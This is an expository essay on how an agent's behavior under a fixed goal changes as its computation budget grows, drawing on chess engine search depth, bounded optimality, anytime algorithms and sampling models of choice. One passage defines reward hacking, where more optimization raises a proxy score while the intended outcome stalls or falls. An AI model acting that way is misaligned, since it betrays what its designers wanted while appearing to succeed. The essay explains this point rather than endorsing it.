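# How Behavior Under a Fixed Goal Changes as the Optimization Budget Grows

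## What is held fixed, what grows, and what it means to converge

An agent needs resources such as time, memory, computation and repeated trials to work out which actions serve its goal. The optimization budget is how much of these resources the agent may use to find better actions. Economists, computer scientists and game theorists have all studied how behavior depends on this budget when the goal stays the same. This dependence matters to anyone who has seen a system work on a small budget and wants to predict what it will do on a large one.

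Chess programs show this effect. In 1987 the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed the players at a Brussels tournament a composed endgame that only Mikhail Tal solved. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, gave the position to Stockfish 14, a leading chess engine. Stockfish searches in rounds, each deeper than the last, and has a best move after every round. At a nominal depth of 30 half-moves (one half-move is one player's turn), it ranked a knight capture first and put White's chance of winning at about 11 percent. The winning move, a knight check, was not in its top five. At depth 39 it ranked the check first and put White's chance of winning at about 94 percent.

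In an earlier draft of the same paper, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) timed a single run on an ordinary processor, which took 77 seconds to reach depth 30 and a little over 18 minutes to reach depth 39. The program's goal stayed the same throughout. At depth 30, the top move in that run was a pawn promotion, which also misses the win. The delay probably comes from the engine's shortcuts. The winning line gives up material on White's third move, and Stockfish searches moves that look unpromising less deeply than the nominal depth suggests. With unlimited time, the shortcuts stop mattering and the engine converges on the best line.

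### Goal, policy and budget

A goal here is a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. In chess, that might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A policy's expected value is the average number the goal assigns to its outcomes, taken over chance and the situations the agent will meet. The ideal policy is the one with the highest expected value, given unlimited computation.

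Computation takes time and resources, so the ideal policy is mostly a point of reference. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) define the perfectly rational agent in this way and add that none exists outside trivial environments. Their example of a program that is right in principle but useless in practice is a chess program that always chooses a correct move but can take 10<sup>50</sup> times the available time.

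The economist Herbert Simon had made the case for studying limited agents forty years earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do, or could, act like "economic man", who knows his options, can rank every outcome and can compute the best choice. Simon proposed treating limits on computation as constraints on choice, like an animal's top speed. One result is an agent that looks for something good enough, such as a person selling a house who sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions where eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, and needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each. This line of work became known as bounded rationality. Bounded optimality, a later and stricter standard, requires the best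 program that a given machine can run.

Budgets come in several forms:

- search steps, such as the positions a chess engine examines;
- samples, the number of candidate answers a system draws before keeping one (best-of-n means drawing n and keeping the one that scores highest);
- training compute, which goes into adjusting the policy before anyone uses it;
- reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a language model writes on the way to its answer;
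- divergence, the distance that a designer lets a policy move from the one it started as.

Clock time and money can stand in for most of these, though the budget set may differ from the budget spent. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which the language model Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 reasoning tokens when prompted to use 256, and 735 when prompted to use 1,024, with little change in accuracy.

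A larger token budget does not always help, because its effect depends on how the tokens are used. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models one, two or four times the token budget of a single answer. On programming tasks, the models used the doubled budget to write a second candidate program and check against the problem's public examples. This turned 31 failures into successes and lost no tasks. With the fourfold budget, each model wrote a third candidate and judged among the candidates itself, which gained 18 tasks and lost 61, an average drop of 8.6 percentage points. Much of the loss came from cases where the judge returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available candidate in those cases turned the drop into a gain of 3.6 points without using more tokens.

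### Better search and new options

The house seller from earlier now has three offers, and she can spend another week either studying them or waiting for a fourth. Studying can at best lead her to the best of the three, but waiting may bring a better one. The fourth offer may also be of a different kind, such as one from a buyer who would rent the house back to her, which would give her reason to drop a plan she had settled on. Extra budget spent studying the same options moves an agent toward a fixed ideal policy, while extra budget that brings new options can change the ideal policy.

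Simon drew a related distinction between the options objectively open to an agent and those it considers. The check in Plaskett's puzzle was legal at every depth, so extra time improved Stockfish's search among the same moves. But an available option can still get almost no attention. Maharaj and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose search is guided by a neural network, on a corrected version of the puzzle. (The original has a flaw that lets Black escape checkmate, though White still wins.) Of the 60 million positions Leela examined, 92 percent followed the knight capture and 0.36 percent followed the winning check, and it did not find the forced mate. After the experimenters supplied the first move, Leela found the rest of the mate by examining about 5.5 million positions.

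With language models the two effects are usually mixed, because each new sample adds a candidate and also makes it harder to choose among them. Yang and colleagues separate the effects by writing the chance of a correct submission as the chance that at least one candidate is correct, times the chance of submitting a correct one given that one exists. On identical sets of candidate programs, choosing by the public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500 and choosing by the model's own judgment gave 376, so the difference comes entirely from selection.

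### Optimization in bits, and KL divergence

Optimization can be measured by its result as well as by the seconds or search steps used. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed starting with the probability that an unoptimized process would produce an outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that probability is the optimization in bits. An unoptimized process choosing among eight equally likely outcomes has a 2/8 chance of getting the second best or better, so an agent that achieves the second best has exerted 2 bits. Picking the best of 1,000,000 equally likely options counts as log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance, so an agent that searches by blind sampling needs about as many new draws to get from 20 bits to 21 as it needed to reach 20.

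The measure has known weaknesses. It depends on the baseline, and *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the phrase "a million random tries" doesn't make clear what a random try is. Even with a clear baseline, the phrase is imprecise, since a million independent draws from a million equally likely options will include the best one only 63 percent of the time. The measure also uses only the ranking of outcomes, so, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out, the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Finally, a high score need not mean that an agent used many resources, because a lucky or well-designed agent can reach 20 bits with few.

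Machine learning researchers more often use KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far a distribution has moved from a starting point. The starting point is the base policy π₀, the distribution over outputs before any selection or further training. For a new policy π,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π₀(x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs x. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats and the base-two logarithm gives it in bits. If π₀ spreads its probability evenly over a million options and π always picks the best one, the divergence is log 1,000,000, which is 13.8 nats or 19.9 bits, the same number as before. The agreement is a feature of the example. A policy that always picked the worst of the million would have the same KL divergence of 19.9 bits, and Yudkowsky's measure would give it zero. KL divergence registers movement and is blind to whether the movement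 was an improvement.

KL divergence is still useful because it puts very different methods on one axis. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plotted both best-of-n and reinforcement learning (training by reward) against it. Reinforcement learning tended to make slower progress per unit of divergence, so equal divergence does not mean equal improvement. KL divergence becomes a budget when a designer caps it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) does this by maximizing the expected score subject to a divergence of at most K.

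### Settling the score and settling the choice

V(b) is the expected value that an agent reaches with budget b. The agent converges in value if V(b) approaches the ideal value as b grows, and converges in action if its choices stop changing once b is large enough. Neither kind of convergence guarantees the other.

Suppose an agent must choose between an option worth 1.000 and one worth 0.999. It cannot see these values, so it estimates each by averaging noisy trials with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 trials per option, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.014, fourteen times the true gap, and the agent picks the worse option about 47 percent of the time. The expected loss is under 0.0005, so the agent has almost no value left to gain, but its choice is nearly random and may well change if it runs another batch. Reducing the error rate to about 2 percent takes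 about 8 million trials per option. If the two options were exactly equal, the agent could keep switching between them forever without losing any value.

How much a small loss reveals about an agent's behavior depends on the gap in value between its options. If two options differ in value by δ, an agent that picks the worse one with probability q loses δ × q on average. A loss far below δ therefore means that the agent almost always chooses correctly. When δ is tiny, the loss is small whichever option the agent picks, so a good score is little evidence of what it will do.

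Choices can also settle while the value stays poor. An agent that never reconsiders its first idea has converged in action immediately, even if the idea is bad. Because expected value is an average over situations, it can also hide choices that stay wrong. An engine that misplayed Plaskett's position at every budget would have almost the same average tournament result, because positions like it are extremely rare in real games.

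Researchers who work with chess engines already distinguish between when the choice of move settles and when its evaluation does. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) records the time, depth or number of positions at which Stockfish first finds the move it will choose after its longest search. It separately records when the engine's evaluation of that move first comes close to its final value. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) considers only value. It estimates the benefit of thinking in a position from how much a deep search improves on the move found by a shallow one, so switching between two equally good moves would count as no benefit. Across more than 12 million online games, players spent longer on positions where this benefit was larger.

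Convergence in action is also hard to recognize during a run. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted language models at regular intervals and made them state their current answer. On one mathematics problem, a model answered 37 ten times in a row, then reached the correct answer, 46, when allowed to continue. Of that model's 1,500 runs, 736 abandoned an answer on which successive checks had agreed, and 84 percent of those 736 ended correctly. This happens partly because the interruption forces the model to state an answer before it has reached one. Whatever the cause, repeated identical answers are weak evidence that the answer will stay the same with more budget.

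### Which goal is the fixed one

In chess, the score matches the purpose because everybody wants the engine to win. In other tasks, the two can differ. The proxy reward is the score that a procedure optimizes, and the true reward is the outcome that the designers wanted the score to represent. For Aouad and colleagues, the true reward is human preference, which the optimizer never observes, and the proxy is a model fitted to people's comparisons between pairs of answers. When the two rewards differ, a larger budget can raise the proxy while the true reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that fail to serve the true reward or damage it.

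The proxy is the goal held fixed throughout, so ideal pursuit means getting the highest possible proxy reward, regardless of what anyone thinks of the result. An agent that disappoints its designers more as its budget grows may still be converging on its ideal policy.

### Three questions

With these terms in place, the subject divides into three questions about an agent whose goal stays constant while its budget grows.

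1. Does its behavior converge, and if so, in value, in action or in both?
2. Does its behavior change in kind along the way, by switching to a different strategy, or does it only carry out the same strategy better?
3. Does any budget mark a threshold, with limited pursuit of the goal below it and ideal pursuit above it?

Plaskett's puzzle gives a clear answer only to the first question, and only for Stockfish, whose choice converges given enough time. Stockfish moves from a capture in a lost-looking position to a winning sacrifice, and whether that counts as a change in kind depends on how finely one sorts strategies. Its choice on the original puzzle flipped somewhere between depth 30 and depth 39. On the corrected puzzle, it found the winning move at depth 37 in the 2021 draft and at around depth 40 in the published tests, while Leela had not found it after 60 million positions. These figures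 don't establish a threshold in the sense of the third question, because each describes one engine on one position and such a threshold would have to hold for the agent's behavior as a whole.

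## The best program for a limited machine

Stockfish's shortcuts are probably why it is slow to find the winning check in Plaskett's puzzle, but it would be a weaker player without them. It would spend most of its time on bad moves and see less far ahead in ordinary games. Although the shortcuts look like a defect when we judge the engine by one move, they look like good design when we judge it by its results over many timed games. Russell and Subramanian built their theory of limited agents on the idea that we should judge the whole program rather than each move it makes.

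### Programs instead of moves

Perfect rationality gives an agent no time to work out the best action. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the action that would have been best when it started thinking, so even a hopelessly slow chess program can meet this standard. A third standard requires the agent to choose the most useful computations for each decision, but estimating their value also takes computation. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by defining the optimal program as the one that performs best on the given machine, with any delay counted against it.

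Let M be a machine and E a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected value that program l achieves when it runs on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that M can run,

where argmax means the l that makes V largest. The perfectly rational agent comes from the same maximization over every possible policy, including policies that no program could carry out in time.

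Because M has finite memory, it can run only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must be the best. Finding it is hard because there can be so many. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

The designer sets V from outside the agent by deciding what counts as a good outcome, so a program can be bounded-optimal without containing any description of the goal. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) takes a similar view of agents in general, arguing that a theorist can score how well things go for an agent that does not explicitly represent the score. The best program for a larger machine therefore need not share any part with the best program for a smaller one, even when the goal is the same.

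### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the zip code on a letter and sends the letter to a bin. The right bin earns 1 and the wrong bin earns 0. The machine can also reject a letter, which is at least as good as missorting it. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine jams if it is still holding one letter when the next arrives. In the model, the machine receives a signal for each new letter just in time to act on its best answer.

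The machine can choose among 40 neural networks that take between 1 and 40 seconds to read an address. A network that runs for t seconds reads it correctly with probability 1 − e<sup>−0.9t</sup>, which is 59 percent for one second, 83 percent for two and 99 percent for five. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the signal comes, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished. If none has finished, it rejects the letter.

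If the agent knew exactly when the next letter would come, the best program would run one network, the most accurate that could finish in time. When arrivals are uncertain, running a fast network first can be better because it provides an answer to fall back on, though it also delays the slower, more accurate network. In simulations, the best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7 percent better on the same hardware. Its lead grew as arrivals became more variable. The 7 percent depends on an assumed accuracy curve, so it is weak evidence about real sorting offices. The simulations do show that the best program depends on what the agent knows about its deadline as well as on the speed of its machine.

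### What a faster machine changes

A smaller example from the same paper has three procedures. Procedure A takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. If the machine must act after exactly 6 seconds, the best it can do is run B and score 0.5.

On a machine that is 25 percent faster, C finishes in 5.6 seconds, so the best program runs C alone and scores 0.7. That program would score nothing on the slower machine. No program is best on both machines, because a program has to start with B to score 0.5 on the slower one, and on the faster one a program that starts with B doesn't finish C until 9.6 seconds, which is too late.

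The definition doesn't require B and C to have anything in common. B might look up stored answers while C searches through possibilities. So a steady rise in the best achievable score from one machine to the next isn't evidence that the programs use the same method. Someone who had studied B closely on the slower machine could still know nothing about how C works.

This example also has a budget threshold between limited and ideal pursuit. A machine at least one sixth faster than the original can finish C, and no procedure on the list is better than C. But this threshold depends on knowing the deadline. If the deadline falls at random within a ten-second window, running C alone on a machine k times as fast as the original scores an average of 0.7 × (1 − 0.7/k), for any k above 0.7. That is 0.21 on the original machine and 0.58 on one four times as fast. The average approaches 0.7 as k grows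 but never reaches it, because the deadline can always arrive before C is done.

Since strict optimality can be so sensitive to the machine, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property on M if there is some constant k such that

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run,

where kM is a version of M with k times the speed or k times the memory. (This is the average-case version. The worst-case version compares the lowest scores in environments above a certain complexity.) Computer scientists treat sorting methods in the same spirit when they ignore constant factors in running time. A program that meets the standard needs only better hardware to match anything its rivals can do on M.

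Because l runs on the faster machine and its rivals run on the old one, meeting the standard doesn't show that l is a good choice for the faster machine. With the random deadline, running A and then B ties for the best score on M, 0.25, so that program meets the standard with k = 1. On a machine four times as fast, it scores 0.44, well below C's 0.58, and no speedup can raise its score above 0.5, the value of B. Measured against the rivals available on the faster machine, it fails the standard for every k.

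One program can still be nearly optimal under every kind of time pressure if it runs on a faster machine. Russell and Subramanian build it by running the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose another program on M has to stop at time t. The series includes a program for some deadline between t and 2t, which is at least as good. On M, the series would complete that program before time 4t, because all the stages so far take less than twice as long as the last one. A machine four times as fast completes it by time t. With the three procedures and the random deadline, this universal program scores 0.55 on the faster machine, which is better than any program on M but slightly worse than running C alone on the faster machine. The schedule stays the same as the budget grows, but each stage can use a different method.

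Russell and Subramanian speculate that for very small machines, a slight change in speed or size changes the best design. For larger machines, they expect designs that are good up to a constant factor to stay good over a wide range, until the machine is powerful enough to compute ideal decisions outright. This would be fairly reassuring for anyone extrapolating from a mid-sized system, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

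### How many samples before acting

People face a version of the mail sorter's problem whenever they have to decide how long to think. *One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) models a person who chooses between two options by imagining possible outcomes. Each imagined outcome is a sample, and the person picks the option that most samples favor. If the options are two routes to the airport and one is faster on 70 percent of days, each sample favors that route with probability 0.7.

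The chance of picking the better route is higher than the chance of picking the route that is faster that day, because even the better route is slower 30 percent of the time. If q is the chance of picking the better route, the chance of picking the faster one that day is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

| Samples | Picks the better route | Is right on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
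| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 66.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

Samples take time that the person could spend on the next decision. Suppose a sample takes one unit of time and acting takes *a* units. Suppose also that picking the better option always earns a point and a mistake earns nothing. One sample then earns 0.7/(*a* + 1) points per unit of time and three samples earn 0.784/(*a* + 3), so one sample does better when *a* is below about 15.7. When *a* is below 2.5, guessing without any samples does better still. If the point instead goes to whichever option turns out to be right on that occasion, as in the model of Vul and colleagues, extra samples add less, and one sample does better than three until *a* reaches about 33.5.

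The person usually doesn't know that the figure is 0.7, so Vul and colleagues average over all possible probabilities. They find that if a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, one sample is best when *a* is below about 10. They speculate that 10 is a reasonable figure for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds.

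A person who takes one sample picks the better option 70 percent of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. In this model, it is the best use of limited time, even though always picking the better option would be right more often. As each sample takes less time, the best number of samples rises and the person moves toward maximizing, which means picking the better option every time. Both the person's choices and the value of those choices converge to the ideal. Only the step from guessing to sampling looks like a change in kind. After that, the procedure stays the same while the number of samples grows. No finite number of samples guarantees ideal behavior, because a majority of them can always be wrong.

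Some evidence suggests that people adjust in this way. Vul and colleagues reanalyzed 25 experiments on probability matching and estimated how many samples people had used from their choices. The estimates were higher where maximizing had a larger advantage over matching, with a correlation of 0.61. However, both quantities are calculated partly from the same payoff probabilities, which could explain some of the correlation. The estimates also assume that people were sampling.

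A small sample is a poor basis for a decision when a rare outcome matters enormously. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where five outcomes in six are harmless and three samples would all miss the bullet 58 percent of the time. They suggest that an agent could protect itself by imagining high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* similarly argues that people's tendency to overweight extreme events may be a rational use of limited time. If so, the best method for a limited agent includes a distortion that an agent with unlimited time would not need.

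### Who finds the best program?

The main objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program may be harder than the problem the program is meant to solve. An agent that decides how much to think must also think about that decision, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian stop the regress by having a designer find the best program once. But Das (2006) points out in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* that the designer's problem is typically intractable too, and that even a designer who had found the best program might be unable to prove it was the best.

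Finding the best program is manageable in restricted cases. For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian give a method that finds the best order for n networks in time proportional to n² times the networks' total running time. They also show that a designer can learn the networks from examples. If each learned network comes within ε of the best one with its running time, and each estimate of a network's quality is off by at most ε′, then with high probability the resulting program loses at most ε + 2ε′ in value. This guarantee covers only value, so the learned program can score very close to the best and still run different networks in a different order. Russell and Subramanian expect the strict standard to be hard to reach for richer kinds of program.

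Psychologists have a different candidate for the designer. Resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out as a general method, applies bounded optimality to the human mind. The researcher describes the problem a mental ability solves, lists the operations the mind could use and what they cost, and derives the procedure with the best balance of benefit and cost:

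h* = argmax (expected utility of the result − expected cost of running h), over all procedures h that the brain can run.

The researcher then compares the predictions with what people do and revises the assumptions. The models usually penalize time and mental effort, although some penalize KL divergence from a default policy instead. Lieder and Griffiths reply to the objection that this maximization is intractable by saying that people never have to solve it themselves. Evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it already, and the person only has to run the resulting program.

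Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this moves the difficulty without removing it. Evolution would have to search a class of minds that take little computation to run and find one that performs well enough on average across a given set of situations, while keeping its resource use within a limit. They prove that this problem is NP-hard even though the mind only has to be good enough rather than optimal, so it almost certainly has no fast general solution.

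The most surprising result is that classical rationality is easy to evolve. One short program, which tries every action and keeps the best, is correct in every situation, but it takes far too long to run. Good programs for limited minds are easy to run but hard to find.

This result is a serious problem for the claim that evolution has given people optimal procedures, but it concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast method that works for every possible set of situations, and the situations that real organisms meet may be much easier. Rich and colleagues allow for this, and suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way nobody has yet explained. They guess that evolution solved part of the problem and left minds able to configure their own strategies.

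Approximate solutions exist for small problems. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) trained a program to choose its next computation by adjusting a few weights in a simple formula. In one test, it could gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, with a penalty for each, before making a yes-or-no prediction. It performed almost as well as possible on this test and on two harder problems, though all three were toy problems. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* uses machine learning to derive the best procedures for choosing among gambles when people can see the probabilities but must look up the payoffs.

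Lieder and Griffiths also expect people's procedures to be imperfect, because evolution and learning have limits too, and they call resource rationality a "methodological device" rather than a complete theory of the mind. This claim is weaker than the one their critics sometimes attack, which makes it easier to defend but harder to test. For example, Lieder and Griffiths report that people in simple perceptual tasks gather more evidence than would earn the most reward. A researcher can take this as a failure of the theory or as a sign that the model left out some penalty.

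Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends the second reading, arguing that a gap between the optimal model and real behavior is useful because it can reveal unknown limits, which researchers then build into the next model. That seems right as long as the newly discovered limit also predicts something else. If researchers can add a limit only to close the gap, they can make almost any behavior look optimal.

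For artificial agents, Das recommends using the best known program for the problems the agent is likely to face. This is sensible engineering, and it means the agent's behavior depends on two budgets, the computation it can use when it runs and the work that went into finding its program. A designer who discovers a better program can change what the agent does without changing its goal or its machine.

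## Search that can be stopped at any time

Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter doesn't know when the next letter will come, so it runs a fast network first to have an answer ready if the letter comes early. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, named procedures of this kind anytime algorithms. They can stop at any moment and return their best answer so far, and the value of that answer depends on how long they have run. Stockfish is an example, because it has a preferred move after every round of search. A single run passes through every budget up to the one where it stops, so these programs are a good place to look for convergence.

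### Performance profiles

A program can plan delivery routes by starting with an arbitrary route and swapping two stops whenever the swap shortens the route. A designer can run the program on many lists of addresses and plot the average quality of its routes against running time. This curve is the program's performance profile.

Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, lists seven properties that a designer would like such a program to have:

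- measurable quality: someone can determine exactly how good an answer is;
- recognizable quality: the program itself can determine this cheaply as it runs;
- monotonicity: the answer never gets worse with more time;
- consistency: quality depends in a predictable way on running time and on the input;
- diminishing returns: the largest improvements come early;
- interruptibility: the program has some answer whenever it stops;
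- preemptability: it can pause and resume with little extra work.

The route planner can have all of these. The length of a route is easy to add up, and if the program always keeps the shortest route it has found, its answer can't get worse. A chess engine, however, has to rely on its own estimate of how good a move is, because knowing exactly would require solving the game from there.

Diminishing returns make it easy to decide when to stop. Suppose the expected quality of the planner's output after t seconds is 1 − e<sup>−t</sup>, and each second of delay reduces the result's value by 0.1. The planner should run until quality is rising by less than 0.1 per second, which happens after 2.3 seconds, at a quality of 0.9. If each second of delay reduces the value by only 0.01, it should run for 4.6 seconds and reach 0.99. This rule can fail for a program whose quality rises in jumps, because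 a flat stretch may come just before a large improvement.

Contract algorithms must be given their deadline before they start, while interruptible algorithms can be stopped without warning. The doubling schedule behind Russell and Subramanian's universal program turns any contract algorithm into an interruptible one, given a machine four times as fast.

An interruptible program takes the same path on a given input whatever the deadline, so a long run includes everything a short run would have done. A contract program with an hour might use the first fifty minutes to build a table that it would never start if it had only ten minutes, so its behavior on short deadlines can be a poor guide to its behavior on long ones.

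### The value of computation

More thinking is useful only if it might change what the agent does. A chess player with one legal move gains nothing by studying the position before playing it. If μ<sub>i</sub> is the agent's current estimate of the value of option i, and c is the cost of a computation, then

value of the computation = E[max μ<sub>i</sub> afterwards] − max μ<sub>i</sub> now − c,

where E is the expected value over the possible results. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, develop the theory of agents that choose their computations this way.

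Suppose a player wins 70 percent of her games with a familiar opening and is considering a new one. She knows nothing about the new opening, so she treats every winning rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and estimates it at 50 percent. She can test it by simulating games on a computer. One simulated win would raise her estimate only to 67 percent, so a single simulation can't change her choice and has no value on its own. Two wins in a row would raise it to 75 percent. That happens a third of the time and raises her chance of winning by 5 percentage points, so a plan to simulate up to two games is worth about 0.017 wins. She would stop if she lost the first game, so the plan uses 1.5 simulations on average. It is worthwhile if she values the computing time for each simulation at less than about 0.011 wins.

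An agent that looks only one computation ahead would stop here at once. Hay and colleagues prove that this short-sighted rule never continues when the best rule would stop, but it can stop far too early. Anyone who stops a search because the last few steps changed nothing can also stop too early.

The theory also limits how many simulations are worth running. If each simulation subtracts 0.001 wins from the player's score, she never runs more than 207 under her best plan. She runs at most 45 on average, because knowing the new opening's exact winning rate would be worth only 0.045 wins to her.

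In other problems, the average number of simulations is bounded, but the number in a single run is not. Suppose the familiar opening wins half the time and the new one wins either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. If each simulation takes little enough compute, it is worth simulating the new opening until its wins and losses differ by two. The difference can stay below two for any number of games, although the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length.

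Leela Chess Zero plays the move that its search has visited most. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the search stops early once no other move can overtake the leader. For example, if the leader is 200 visits ahead and only 100 visits are left, the remaining visits cannot change which move it plays.

### How often deeper search changes the move

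Chess programmers have measured how a program's choice of move converges by letting it search deeper and counting how often its preferred move changes. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn did this in 1997 with Hyatt's program Crafty. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with the program DarkThought, searching 343 positions to a depth of 14 plies, or half-moves. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, both programs still changed their best move an average of 16 percent of the time when they searched one ply deeper. DarkThought's rate fell to 13.7 percent at the last ply, but Heinz found no clear trend toward fewer changes.

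Between 30 and 50 percent of the new best moves were ones the program had never ranked first at any earlier depth. The others were moves it had ranked first before. Often the program switched between two moves of nearly equal value, ranking one first at odd depths and the other at even depths. Such switches lose little or no value. The moves that had never ranked first are more relevant to whether behavior changes in kind, though a new move can still belong to the same strategy.

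Moves that people admire tend to appear late in a search. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) reports that moves users called brilliant had lower estimated winning chances than other moves when the engine had searched only 10 positions, but higher chances as the search grew. A small search would have passed over many of them, as Stockfish passed over the knight check in Plaskett's puzzle.

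Later experiments did find a decline in the chance that searching one ply deeper produces a new best move. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to depths of up to 20 plies, including searches of 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies, and found that this chance fell exponentially with depth. It fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game. If the chance stayed at 16 percent per ply, the program's choice would keep changing for as long as the search ran. If it starts at 16 percent and falls by a tenth with each ply, the expected number of changes from then on is 0.16/0.1, or 1.6, even if the search never stops. An exponential decline therefore means that the choice eventually settles, provided the decline continues beyond the depths that anyone has measured.

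Chess has no single rate of decline. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran the programs Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The rate depended on how large an advantage one side had and, to some extent, on the phase of the game and the number of pieces left. It also depended on the quality of the program's evaluation function, the formula that scores a position without searching further, so these experiments partly measure the program rather than the game.

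Play kept improving with deeper search, even while the program's choice of move kept changing. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scored roughly 80 percent of the possible points, and that the benefit shrinks with depth, as it does in Othello and checkers.

These programs are decades old, but recent engines show a similar pattern. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network for two and a half days and tested it with different amounts of search. With 600 visits per move, the program chose the same move as its 10,000-visit search in only 72.4 percent of positions. Its strength against Stockfish 13 rose with each increase in the search budget. The ratings below are in Elo points, where a lead of 200 points means an expected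 score of about 76 percent.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Elo gained per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The gain per doubling falls sharply after 1,000 searches. The difference between the last two gains is within the margin of error, and the runs with the largest budgets also did more searches in parallel, which can make each search less effective. These figures are not evidence that the program had reached its best possible play.

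A chess engine's average evaluation over many positions settles well before its evaluations of individual positions do. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) used Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate the 960 starting positions of a chess variant that shuffles the back row. The average stayed at about a third of a pawn in White's favor as search depth increased, but the extremes changed. The highest evaluation fell from 5.89 pawns at depth 10 to 1.16 at depth 15 and 0.81 at depth 30. The position ranked first at depth 30 had fallen to about 0.5 by depth 40, and its evaluation was still changing. Some of this decline is expected, because the highest of 960 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Even so, a stable average is little evidence that any particular evaluation has converged.

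The old alternation between odd and even search depths is still a concern. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), which checks positions with Stockfish 18 at depths from 12 to 28, includes a safeguard against it.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues come closest to finding a threshold in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. They gave Stockfish pairs of equivalent positions, such as a position and its mirror image with the colors exchanged. In one pair at depth 20, the engine gave the player to move an advantage of 0.66 pawns in one version and 2.17 in the other. The engine examines moves in a different order in the two versions, so it takes different shortcuts. For each position they studied, such differences disappeared beyond a certain depth. That depth varies by position, so it doesn't establish a single budget at which the engine's behavior settles. Agreement between two versions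 of a position also doesn't prove that the shared evaluation is right.

Different engines don't necessarily settle on the same move, either. A reply to casaschi's chess programming forum thread, *How often does an engine change is best move?*, described a test of three engines on 10,000 positions. Their rate of agreement fell from 39.5 percent at depth 1 to 19.8 percent at depth 6. Most of the choices at depth 1 are simple recaptures, which may explain the early agreement. The test stopped at depths far too shallow to show whether agreement rises again in deeper searches.

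### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Deeper search has so far changed moves and improved results, but around 1980 Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found games in which it makes results worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) recounts that researchers were trying to explain why search helps when they found that, in their models, carrying scores back from deep in the game to the current position made the errors larger. They had expected it to make the scores more reliable.

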